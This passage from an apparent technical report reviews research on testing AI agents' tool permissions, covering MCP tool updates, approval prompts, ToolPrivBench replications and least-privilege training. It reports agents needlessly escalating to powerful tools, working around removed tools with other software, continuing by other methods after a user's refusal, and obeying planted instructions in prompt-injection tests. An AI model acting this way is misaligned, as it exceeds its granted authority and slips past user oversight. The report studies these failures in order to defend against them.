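Next, the administrator compares how the two versions behave, by sending both the same inputs and checking the responses and the resulting records. Chen and colleagues' system, ProbeID, automates the comparison of responses. It stores a trusted tool's responses to as many as 512 test inputs, ignores details such as timestamps, and later sends some of the same inputs to the current tool. If a change affects a share φ of inputs, the chance that m randomly chosen inputs will reveal it is

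1 − (1 − φ)^m

The chance of detecting a fault that affects one input in 20 is 34% with 8 inputs and 96% with 64. This calculation assumes that the tool always gives the same response to the same input, so that a single mismatch proves a change. A check that tolerates some mismatch will miss small changes. With thresholds based on worst-case theory, ProbeID accepted a change that affected one input in 20 on 14 of 22 tools, even after trying every stored input.

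Each version needs a fresh copy of the database, because earlier calls can affect later responses. When Chen and colleagues tested a tool that keeps a running count, in all 30 trials their comparison failed to identify the unchanged tool. It succeeded every time once they started each set of test inputs from a clean state.

Comparing the tools doesn't show how the agent will use them. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write updates to 123 MCP servers and gave agents the same tasks before and after the updates. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding and modifying tools reduced performance most, while removing redundant tools or inputs had a negligible effect. That is mildly encouraging for permission cuts, but the office agent's database tool isn't redundant when a request lacks a postcode. The researchers report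 that their updates closely resemble real ones, though suppliers may take more care than a language model to keep existing uses working.

The administrator therefore has the agent repeat some of the firm's past requests with both versions of the editor, including some requests without a postcode. An old score for version 2.3 isn't a good substitute, because the model's provider may have changed something since. The right number of requests depends on how small a loss the firm wants to rule out. The scoring also has to check the records themselves. Chen and colleagues altered an agent's tools to return some wrong values, and these values reached 15 of 16 tasks, but the benchmark still gave the agent a perfect score for task success.

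Suppose the agent completes as many requests with version 2.4 as with 2.3, but in two trials with 2.4 it changes several records when the request named one person. The administrator could refuse the update, or add a rule to the scaffold that rejects any call with more than one record number, test again, and approve version 2.4 with that rule. The approval should list the exact version, its hash and the rule, and lapse if any of them changes.

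Three of the firm's 30 managers then use the new version for two weeks, because real requests will include cases that the test set lacks. Version 2.3 stays available, and the firm decides in advance what would make it return to that version, such as a single edit to the wrong record. The firm also logs the previous value for every edit, because reinstalling the old editor won't repair records that the new one has damaged.

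The administrator can use most of the same steps to test removing the database tool, but must also check that the agent can't do what the tool allowed by other means. In the 2025 joint exercise, agents worked around missing tools by using software still on the machine.

### How often tools change

A firm that plans to test every change needs to know roughly how many to expect. Liu and colleagues also studied the published histories of real servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed entries in the official MCP registry for 89 days, and *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the successive versions listed there. Chen and colleagues repeatedly sent the same inputs to real tools.

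| Source | What they compared | What they found | What they couldn't observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Initial and latest published versions of 515 servers | 54.6% of the initial tools modified (32.5%) or deprecated (22.1%) | Changes in behaviour behind the same definition |
| Bharti | 120 snapshots of the registry | 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days | Tool lists, input schemas and behaviour |
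| Kraishan | Successive versions of 8,900 servers | 51.1% changed their description, packages or network address | Tool definitions and behaviour |
| Chen and colleagues | Responses of 59 tools over eleven weeks | 7 tools changed their responses under unchanged version numbers | Side effects, and inputs they didn't try |

Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring what an agent sees, because they looked at the tools themselves. But their figure covers each server's whole published history, an average of 18 versions, so it doesn't give a rate per month.

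The two registry studies report different rates of change mostly because they are based on different sets of servers. Kraishan found changes in 51.1% of the servers that had published more than one version, and those changed servers make up 21% of the whole registry. That is close to the 24.8% of servers that changed at least once in Bharti's data, although the two studies cover different periods and compare different details.

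Kraishan also reports that 40.6% of the multi-version servers made a "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the description or destination changed. This figure includes every reworded description, even a corrected typing error, so the 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different network host are a better reason to worry. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but an agent that already used such a server could start sending its data to another machine without the host application being notified through the protocol. Kraishan recommends requiring users to consent again after such a move.

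A registry description is a summary of at most 100 characters, separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads, so neither registry study shows how often tool descriptions change. Bharti's data are still useful for planning checks. Although the busiest 5% of servers made 61% of the changes, ranking servers by past changes and rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed later. Bharti recommends rechecking whenever the hash of the text changes, with a regular check of everything as a backstop. A firm could do the same with the tool definitions it uses, and a script can do most of the checking.

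A hash of the definition wouldn't have caught the seven changes in behaviour that Chen and colleagues found. Three were in weather tools, whose answers should change with the weather. Three were in the tools that changed after a reinstall, where only the wording of error messages differed. The seventh was in a tool that recommends technical documentation. By day 55 its responses had drifted completely away from the originals, while two other tools on the same server hadn't changed. The sample consists of read-only tools from 16 reputable servers, so it provides little evidence about tools that write or delete. The researchers excluded another tool whose response changed after someone renamed something on the test machine. That was sensible for a study of suppliers, but a firm would want its own checks to catch such a change.

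### How often anyone asks the user

An unnoticed tool change would do less damage if a person reviewed every destructive action, but most MCP software doesn't include this review by default. Yao and colleagues traced an ordinary tool call through the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts, 25 of them applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. In their default settings, 32 had no approval step, including all 16 toolkits. Seven required user approval before ordinary calls, one based the decision on the tool's annotations, and one used a language model to make the decision.

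Servers rarely make up for this. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories listed in the registry, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation step (95% interval 82 to 95%). Of the 168 tools they found that ask the user for confirmation by default, 130 could still run when the host couldn't relay the request, and 100 of those needed only the model's own confirmation. Part of the reason is that server and host developers rely on each other to ask the user. For example, the developers of a server for mapping software turned its confirmation off by default because they expected hosts to ask.

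When the researchers paired their sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications, the application let the tool run without human approval in 60.7% of the pairs. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5%, so the figure depends heavily on which applications are included. It is also based on default settings, and a firm may have turned approval on.

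One remedy would be for hosts to ask the user about every tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive. This would reduce the unapproved share to 5.4% but produce many needless prompts. Among tools that a first automated search wrongly flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Many harmless tools have no annotations, so the host can't distinguish them from dangerous ones.

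Destructive tools could instead refuse to run unless the server itself gets confirmation from the user. No call would then run without approval, but 71.0% of the pairs would end in a refusal because most hosts can't pass the server's request on to the user.

These figures are about single actions, but they are also relevant to tool changes. If a host never requires approval for actions, installing or updating a tool may be the last decision a person makes before the tool deletes something.

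### What people do when a host asks

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent.

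These are volunteers describing their own habits, so the true level of care may be lower. Software practitioners can also usually read a command, but an office manager may not be able to.

Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. They also describe an experiment by Yan that provides better evidence. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and they had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than approving each action did.

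In the survey, 76.6% of people said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. Removing the office agent's database tool might therefore have a side benefit, because managers will see fewer requests and may read the remaining ones more carefully. None of these studies tested this.

Approving an action can also fail when the software interprets its scope differently from the user. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests, then saw the agent continue by a different method and couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. A manager who refuses a database command may want the agent to find a safer way, or to leave the record alone. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users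 specify which they mean.

They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may click "allow" out of habit or because they have a deadline. For the same reason, a firm shouldn't take a year of such clicks as evidence that its managers have considered the database tool and found it acceptable.

### The approver is part of the tested system

Approval settings can change the result of an evaluation even when the model, tools and tasks stay the same. Yao and colleagues built a small server with a tool for deleting notes and had several hosts delete a note titled "old draft".

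| What stood between the request and the deletion | Result |
|---|---|
| Only an annotation marking the tool as destructive, in five hosts without an approval step | The note was gone, and nobody had seen a prompt |
| A confirmation that the model could give, in the same five hosts | The model gave it |
| A question from the server, in four hosts that couldn't pass it on | No deletion |
| A host that requires approval, with nobody present (Codex CLI) | No deletion |
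| A prompt that the user cancelled (Codex CLI and Crush) | No deletion |

The user had requested this deletion, so a scorer would count the last three rows as failed tasks. If the deletion had been the agent's mistake, the scorer would count them as harm avoided.

Evaluations with hundreds of trials usually run unattended, and hosts handle this differently. In these tests, Codex CLI and Crush both showed an approval prompt when a user was present. Without a user, Codex CLI refuses the call, while Crush approves it automatically. Two testers could therefore get opposite results from hosts that look much the same to their users.

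This can distort a reduced-permission test. Suppose the office agent completes 90 of 100 trials without its database tool. In the other 10, the request lacks a postcode, so the agent calls the tool and can't complete the task without it. Eight of its commands would change the right record and two would damage others. The measured effect of removing the tool then depends on who or what approves the commands.

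| Approver during the test | Success and harm with the tool | Success and harm without it | Apparent effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 98 and 2 | 90 and 0 | 8 fewer successes, 2 fewer harms |
| Automatic refusal | 90 and 0 | 90 and 0 | None |
| A person who stops one of the two harmful commands | 98 and 1 | 90 and 0 | 8 fewer successes, 1 fewer harm |

A trial here succeeds only if the right record changes and no others do. The two harmful commands therefore count as failures whether or not anyone stops them.

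Automatic refusal disables the database tool, so a tester who used that setting would wrongly conclude that the tool makes no difference. Results with human approvers are also hard to reproduce. A volunteer who sees ten prompts in a test will probably catch more mistakes than a manager who sees hundreds in a month, so a test with fresh volunteers may make the tool look safer than it is in the office.

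Yao and colleagues tested unrequested deletions by having the agent read content that pushed it towards deleting a second note, which the user hadn't mentioned. Approval was automatic, and where only an annotation protected the notes, all 180 attempts succeeded. The harm rate was therefore the rate at which the model attempted the deletion, which ranged from 0 to 80 attempts in 80 runs, depending on the model.

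### The objection that approval doesn't make a change safe

Critics can fairly object that approval establishes who is responsible and which version is running, but not that the version is safe. An administrator who tests 50 requests has only about a 5% chance of seeing a fault that affects one request in a thousand. Administrators with deadlines may also come to approve updates as automatically as managers click "allow". If a thousand firms each run a small test of the same update, they may all miss a fault that one large shared test would find.

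Supporters can accept all of this and still defend local approval. A large outside test is better at finding rare faults, and firms should use its results. But those results apply to the version the outside operators tested, and a firm whose tools change unnoticed doesn't know whether it is running that version. Controlling changes also makes damage easier to trace. If wrong addresses start to appear two days after the firm switched to version 2.4, the administrator knows to examine that change first and can go back to the previous version.

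This defence works only if the local test can lead the firm to refuse a change. A firm can check this by occasionally submitting a tool it has deliberately altered, much as Chen and colleagues did. Their automated check reduced the number of tasks with wrong values from 15 of 16 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose stored test inputs never triggered the altered behaviour. A firm that finds such a gap can add the missing inputs before it needs them to test a supplier's update.

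## Do results of reduced-permission tests hold in other settings?

Before testing a permission cut on its own agent, a firm will usually look at the results of similar tests. Several research teams published such tests in 2026, and one of them reran another team's benchmark, which provides some direct evidence on whether the results hold in other settings. But the tests measure different things, so readers who treat them as interchangeable can draw the wrong conclusion from a sound result.

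### Four kinds of permission test

A tester can hide the office agent's database tool or count how often the agent uses it when it doesn't need to. The tester can also have software outside the model reject calls that break a rule, or train the model to prefer the single-record editor and then repeat the count.

| What the tester does | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
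| Hides the tool | Whether tasks still succeed without it | Whether the agent would have misused it |
| Enforces limits outside the model | How many harmful calls get through, and how many useful ones the limits block | Whether the agent would choose well without the limits |
| Leaves the tool available and watches | How often the agent chooses it needlessly | Whether tasks would succeed if it were gone |
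| Trains restraint | Whether the model's choices change in the tested environment | Whether they change elsewhere |

An agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, if the office agent uses its database tool only when a postcode is missing, a tester who watches its choices will find no needless use, but a tester who hides the tool will see requests without a postcode fail.

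Results of enforcement tests depend heavily on which calls the tester sends. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language-model classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this classifier missed 17% of a selected set of 52 overeager actions. It also cites an outside stress test that found a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions falling outside what the classifier covers. The two tests used different actions, so both figures can be right, but a firm that read only the first would expect far better protection than the outside testers found.

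### How ToolPrivBench works

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) introduces the ToolPrivBench benchmark, which measures how often agents choose powerful tools needlessly. It has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare and databases. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, each of which can complete the task alone. Three of the tools are standard and three have higher privileges.

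In one scenario, which is close to the office example, the user asks the agent to record that Sarah Jenkins has a new manager. The standard tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and audit log. One of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to change every corporate directory at once.

The tools and their failures are simulated. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a message that the service is down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The powerful tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns, and the main score is the share of scenarios in which it calls a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones, a behavior this report calls early escalation.

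The design works only if the standard tools can complete their tasks. Yang and colleagues had two language models judge whether each tool could, kept only the tools that both models accepted, and then had two people with AI safety experience check the scenarios.

Across eleven models, early escalation rates ranged from 2.6% to 64.9%, and six models exceeded 30%. Much of this escalation followed the scripted errors. GPT-5.2 turned to a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

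A retry always works in ToolPrivBench, but the office agent's record editor will reject an address without a postcode however often the agent tries. No ToolPrivBench scenario requires a powerful tool, so an agent that never uses one gets a perfect score for restraint. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish an agent that knows when it needs more authority from one that always avoids using it.

### A second team runs the same scenarios

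Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 scenarios on eight models, seven of which Yang and colleagues had also tested. The table gives the percentage of scenarios with early escalation when the agent had no special instruction about privileges.

| Model | Yang and colleagues | Parkinson and colleagues | Difference in points |
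|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.7 | −4.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 18.0 | −3.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 18.6 | −13.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 38.4 | +5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 12.9 | −43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 56.6 | −8.3 |

The first five models, which Parkinson and colleagues rented from hosting companies, ranked in the same order both times. This somewhat supports using the benchmark to compare models, though Kimi and DeepSeek kept their order by only three scenarios. Llama, which the second team ran on its own laptop, went from second worst of the seven to third best.

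Chance can't explain the largest differences. If the scenarios are independent and the average rate is p, the variance of one run's score is at most p(1 − p)/544. For DeepSeek, the standard error of the difference between two runs is therefore at most 2.6 points, and the actual difference is five times that. For Qwen3.5, the limit is 2.9 points, so its 5.1-point rise could still be chance. Chance alone could produce larger differences than those for Claude and Kimi.

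Some of the more detailed results were similar in both studies. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool as its first call in 0.9% of scenarios in each, so the gap between 9.7% and 5.7% comes entirely from what the model did after an error. The fields also ranked in a similar order. Averaged over each study's models, early escalation was most common in media tasks, followed by infrastructure, with healthcare at or near the bottom.

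### What might explain the differences

Parkinson and colleagues call the comparison indicative only, because the two studies differed in how the models chose their words, the order of the tools and the machines that served the models. Yang and colleagues reshuffled the six tools without recording a seed, the starting number that would let others recreate the order, while Parkinson and colleagues used one fixed order per scenario across all models. Yang and colleagues used the providers' own versions of some models and served others themselves. Parkinson and colleagues ran the three smaller models on a laptop and reached the five larger ones through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies.

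The instructions may have differed too. Yang and colleagues print a default prompt under which the agent "may try other tools or retry" when a tool fails, and should stop once the request is satisfied. Parkinson and colleagues print a prompt, which they attribute to the original study, that lists retrying before trying alternatives and adds that the agent should select the most appropriate tool. The order could matter because, in this test, a retry always works and switching tools can lead the agent to a powerful one.

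Llama is the most puzzling case, because the model is downloadable, so its developer can't have changed it between the two studies. In the repetition, it never moved to a powerful tool after an error. It either retried a standard tool or, in 96 scenarios, called a tool that didn't exist, which ended the trial. Even if all 96 trials would otherwise have ended in early escalation, the rate would have been about 31%, far below the published 55.9%, so something else in the setup must have mattered. The laptop version may have stored the model's weights at lower precision, or the software may have presented the tools differently.

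Neither team isolated any of these causes. Running Llama with both prompts on both serving systems would take four runs, or 2,176 trials, and would show whether the prompt or the serving system affects the results. This needn't be expensive, since the second team's 13,600 trials on hosted models cost about $118.

### Early escalation and late escalation

Parkinson and colleagues mainly tested whether an agent makes better choices when it can see how powerful each tool is. They labelled every tool description with a privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. For example, the tool that writes directly to the employee database was labelled "administer" with a cost of 8. They compared these labels with an instruction to follow least privilege and retry at the same privilege level before going higher, and with the labels and instruction combined. The agent could still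 call any tool.

In each pair below, the first number is the percentage of scenarios with early escalation, and the second is the percentage the agent completed without any powerful tool.

| Model | Nothing added | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 / 11.9 | 1.1 / 14.7 | 0.7 / 30.0 | 0.9 / 20.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 50.9 | 2.4 / 52.4 | 1.5 / 68.9 | 0.0 / 65.8 |
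| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 14.2 | 3.9 / 19.9 | 1.7 / 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 / 3.9 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 5.0 / 18.8 | 0.9 / 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 18.8 | 19.1 / 21.5 | 9.9 / 39.5 | 2.9 / 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 / 69.1 | 3.9 / 41.4 | 7.9 / 63.4 | 2.0 / 51.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 / 6.4 | 40.6 / 5.0 | 29.8 / 11.0 | 16.2 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 / 11.8 | 48.0 / 14.0 | 21.3 / 24.4 | 6.8 / 31.2 |

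With the labels, the rate of early escalation fell on every model, though Claude's drop was too small to distinguish from chance. But the share of tasks completed safely hardly changed for most models, and Llama's dropped by 28 points because it called non-existent tools more often.

The benchmark stops counting escalation as early once the agent has tried all three standard tools. In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article. Without labels, Qwen3.5 tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it got errors from all three standard tools before calling the same powerful tool. The benchmark scores the first trial as over-privileged and the second as acceptable, although a retry would have worked in both. With labels and the instruction together, the model retried the first tool and succeeded.

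On DeepSeek, the direction of the labels' effect depends on the measure. The labels cut early escalation from 18.6% to 5.7%, but the share of scenarios with any use of a powerful tool rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. Here are all of DeepSeek's trials by outcome, in percent, including a control in which the added text gave only each tool's typical response time.

| Added to the test | Early escalation | Late escalation | Completed with standard tools only | Not completed |
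|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.6 | 44.3 | 3.9 | 33.3 |
| Labels | 5.7 | 65.6 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Instruction | 5.0 | 62.3 | 18.8 | 14.0 |
| Labels and instruction | 0.9 | 50.4 | 30.7 | 18.0 |
| Response times | 30.7 | 53.3 | 3.1 | 12.9 |

Even the rise in any use can be interpreted in more than one way. DeepSeek answered without calling a tool in 32.7% of scenarios without labels and 21.9% with them. When it did call a tool, it ended up using a powerful one in 93% of trials without labels and 91% with them. So the labels made DeepSeek act more often and escalate later, but had almost no effect on whether it escalated once it started calling tools.

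The response times, which were meant to be irrelevant, raised DeepSeek's early escalation by 12.1 points, almost as much as the labels lowered it. A little under half of that rise came from DeepSeek acting in more scenarios. The effect was smaller for the other models, and only Qwen3-8B's increase of 5.7 points was also statistically significant. The labels' benefit for DeepSeek is therefore 12.9 points compared with plain descriptions and 25.0 points compared with descriptions that include response times. Suppliers often reword tool descriptions, and this result suggests that a harmless-looking edit could shift a permission test's result by as much as the change being tested.

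Claude escalated early least often of the eight models but completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any means. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. This behaviour might suit a firm that wants a person to decide what happens next, while a firm that runs the agent overnight might prefer Qwen3.5, which completed more tasks without a powerful tool but escalated early far more often.

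### From scripted failures to a real office

ToolPrivBench makes every standard tool fail on first use, which is far more often than tools fail in most offices. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the failures, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios. With the failures present, it escalated early in 56.6%. If standard tools failed in this way for 5% of a firm's requests, a rough estimate of how often the model would use a powerful tool is 0.95 × 8.1 + 0.05 × 56.6, or 10.5%. A firm can measure its own failure rate from its logs, but the estimate also assumes that its tools fail the way the benchmark's do, with brief errors that go away on a second try. The researchers tested the failure-free version only on the three local models.

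The form of the label also seems to matter. The researchers tried other forms with the two smaller Qwen models on 100 of the scenarios. Showing only the privilege class lowered early escalation by 13 points on Qwen3-8B but raised it by 1 point on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Showing a cost of low, medium or high lowered it by 16 and 23 points respectively. The margins of error are about 9 points, so these results are only suggestive. But the annotations that real tools carry under the Model Context Protocol, such as the read-only label, are closer to a bare class than to a cost out of ten, so they may not have the effect seen in the main experiment.

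The main experiment was also a best case for labels, because the costs perfectly separated standard from powerful tools in every scenario. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted the costs, and an independent rater agreed with the privilege class for 82% of a sample of 150 tools. The labels still helped when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. This suggests that labels can tolerate some honest mistakes, but it also means that agents will follow a wrong label, including one written by an attacker.

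Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each condition once, with one order of the tools, so they can't separate their reported effects from variation between runs or tool orders. Their confidence intervals account for chance variation that affects each scenario independently, but not for anything that shifts many scenarios at once, such as a tool order that happens to favour one condition or a change at the hosting company between conditions. The tools were also simulated, with errors written in advance.

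Results for the least-privilege instruction varied even more between teams than the baseline rates did. Yang and colleagues concluded that such instructions help only to a limited degree once failures occur. Parkinson and colleagues found that one cut early escalation by 26.8 points on Qwen3-8B and 42.1 points on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Tu and Tu also ran all 544 scenarios, on Qwen3.5-4B, and found a drop of only 4.0 points, from 45.2% to 41.2%. All three teams found that the instruction helps, so a firm can reasonably expect some benefit. It can't know how much until it tries the instruction, because the teams used different models and setups and slightly different wording.

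### Training a model to hold back

Yang and colleagues also trained models to prefer standard tools. They first showed the models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for completing tasks with standard tools and penalised them for early escalation. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed.

None of the training scenarios appeared in the evaluation, but the researchers built both sets on the same plan, and in both the standard tools fail once and then work. A model could therefore score well by learning to retry any tool that fails, without learning anything about privilege. Retrying would help with temporary faults, but it would not fix a problem like Anna Lind's missing postcode.

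Ordinary safety training doesn't also teach models restraint with their permissions. Yang and colleagues tested two models trained with AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. On a test of such requests, one model's harm score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and the other's from 41.9% to 6.7%. Early escalation fell slightly on the first model, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and rose on the second, from 50.4% to 60.7%. A firm therefore can't assume that a model with a good record on harmful requests will be careful with its permissions on harmless ones.

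Tu and Tu provide the clearest example of restraint that didn't carry over. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, on 1,500 tasks in which an agent types commands or calls tools through the Model Context Protocol. Software between the agent and its tools scored every action on six kinds of authority:

- changing data
- running code
- reaching outside the environment
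- reading secrets
- affecting many targets
- making lasting changes

For each task, the researchers set how much of each kind of permission would be enough and counted anything more as excess. In the office example, correcting one address would need some authority to change data but very little breadth, so a command that altered all 400 records would exceed the limit on breadth. An attempt counted even if the software blocked it.

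On 500 tasks kept out of training, the share of trials in which the model succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Most of this gain came from completing more tasks, as the overall success rate rose from about 69% to 99%. In 2,896 trials, the trained model had 988 more successes without excess authority, but only 109 fewer successes that relied on it.

The trained model's restraint carried over to new types of task but not to a different benchmark, ToolPrivBench. The 500 tasks included 200 of types that never appeared in training, and on those the trained model was safe and successful in all 1,020 trials, compared with 689 for the original model. Cutting the detailed instructions to one line hardly changed the trained model's results. On ToolPrivBench with the default prompt, however, its early escalation rate was 45.0%, against 45.2% before training. The new task types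 had the same software, conventions and authors as the training tasks, while ToolPrivBench shared none of these.

When Tu and Tu added a least-privilege instruction, the rate fell to 37.9% for the trained model and 41.2% for the original, so the trained model still did slightly better. They then trained the model on 400 further tasks, half of them based on the kinds of situation in ToolPrivBench but not on its actual scenarios. Its rate fell to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it. They say they chose these tasks after seeing where the model was weak. The improvement shows that the method can teach restraint in a new setting when the training resembles that setting, but not that the model has learned restraint in general.

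The headline figure also comes from the best of three training runs, which differed only in their random starting point. On a smaller set of 206 tasks, the three models reached 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3%, compared with 61.7% before training. Another team using the same training method should expect a large improvement, but probably not 98%. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks and isolated environments around a trained model, because training makes needless requests rarer but doesn't rule any of them out.

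### Hiding risky tools until the agent needs them

Hiding a tool can give a much firmer guarantee, at least in theory. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a filter that decides at every step which tools the model can see. The model sees a risky tool only if using it is a step towards the goal and a trusted step has authorised its use. For example, an agent replying to an email doesn't see the send tool until the recipient has been confirmed.

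They compared this with an earlier filter that shows only the tools needed next but does not account for risk. Seven models from three companies each faced 240 attacks, in which an email or file contained instructions for the agent to send, share or delete something. Each model made the dangerous call in exactly 25% of trials with the earlier filter and in none with the new one.

This agreement across seven models provides almost no information about the models, so it isn't equivalent to reproducing a result seven times. Twenty of the 80 tasks (25%) contained a shortcut on which the earlier filter showed the risky tool too soon. The new filter kept the tool hidden in those tasks, so no model could call it. Seven more models would presumably give the same numbers. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the 25% follows from how they built the tasks, that they wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks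 themselves, and that they haven't tried the filter on an independent benchmark.

A firm needs to know whether its own system meets the conditions for the guarantee. The host must refuse any call to a tool that isn't on the current list, and an attacker must be unable to forge the authorisation. When the researchers let the attacking text forge the authorisation, the rate of dangerous calls returned to 25%. Someone must also have classified every tool's risk correctly, and no visible tool can offer another way to do what a hidden tool does. The agents in the 2025 joint exercise found such alternatives when they lost a tool. If the office agent had a general command line, hiding its database tool might achieve very little.

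The filter can also hide too much. With the penalty for risky tools set too low, it missed the longer, authorised route on some tasks, and half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed. At the recommended setting, none of those tasks failed. A firm would have to find the setting that works for its own tasks, which requires testing on tasks that need the powerful tool, and ToolPrivBench leaves these out.

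### Real tools under attack

Most of this evidence comes from imitation tools, but Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on real ones in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*. Their system, GrantBox, connects an agent to ten working servers with 122 tools for managing cloud machines, databases, email and files. It runs the servers in a container that the tester can reset after any damage. The researchers generated 100 legitimate requests, which needed between five and six tools on average, and 50 malicious instructions to plant in what the agent reads during a task. They paired each legitimate request with five malicious instructions, for a total of 500 attacks per model and scaffold.

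The agents carried out the planted instruction most of the time.

| Model | Decides step by step | Writes a full plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

The effect of the scaffold depended on the model. Having the agent plan first cut the success rate of attacks by about 20 percentage points on GPT-5 and Gemini but had no effect on DeepSeek, which went from the most resistant of the four models to the least. A firm that chose its model from the first column and then switched to a planning scaffold would have chosen the wrong one. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the 500 attacks reuse the same 50 malicious instructions and so aren't independent tests.

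These figures can't confirm or contradict ToolPrivBench's results, because they measure whether an agent obeys an attacker, while ToolPrivBench measures whether it chooses more powerful tools than it needs when nobody is attacking. GrantBox reports success rates by model and type of attack, but not how often agents needlessly use powerful tools on legitimate requests. GrantBox logs every call, so it could also measure that rate, which would be the most useful single addition to the evidence on over-privileged selection. Its real tools make the test harder for others to repeat. Some of the servers manage an actual cloud account, so a second team would first have to set up similar services and fill them with similar data.

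### Companies that removed tools

Firms that build agents sometimes report that their agents improved after they removed tools. *We removed 80 percent of our agent's tools* (2025), by the web hosting company Vercel, describes an internal agent that answers questions about the company's data. After Vercel replaced the agent's specialised tools with a single one, the success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and the agent answered faster and in fewer steps.

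This result does not support least privilege. The one remaining tool can run any command on the command line, so the agent had fewer tools but, if anything, more authority. In the office, the equivalent would be to remove the search tool and the single-record editor and leave only the database tool. The percentages are also hard to interpret without the number of test questions. A rise from 80% to 100% is one extra success with five questions and twenty with a hundred, and only the second would be good evidence of an improvement.

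GitHub reports a smaller gain from a larger test. It cut the default tools of its coding assistant in the editor VS Code from 40 to 13 and added two systems that select further tools to suit the request. Success rates rose by 2 to 5 percentage points on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs on that benchmark can differ by as much, so a gain at the lower end of GitHub's range could be luck unless the company averaged over several runs. GitHub also made the changes together, so the gain can't be credited to removing tools alone. GitHub says that too many tools get in the model's way, an explanation that concerns the number of choices rather than how much damage each could do.

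GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes what happened when the company's code-reviewing agent switched from its own tools for searching and reading code to command-line tools shared with other products. The reviews got worse, although the shared tools worked well elsewhere. GitHub kept the tools and fixed the problem by changing the workflow around them. If its engineers had stopped at the first comparison, they would have concluded that the new tools were unsuitable, when the agent only needed different directions for using them. A firm that sees success fall after a permission cut should likewise check whether different instructions would help before it restores the old permissions. The office agent might work well without its database tool if it were instructed to ask the manager for a missing postcode.

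## What must be recorded so that others can repeat the test

When two operators get different results, they can find the cause only if they know how their tests differed. For example, Llama's results were very different in the two ToolPrivBench studies, and the published details aren't enough to explain why. How much an operator should record depends on whether others will rescore the old trials, rerun the same package, or rebuild the test from its description.

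### Rescoring, rerunning and rebuilding

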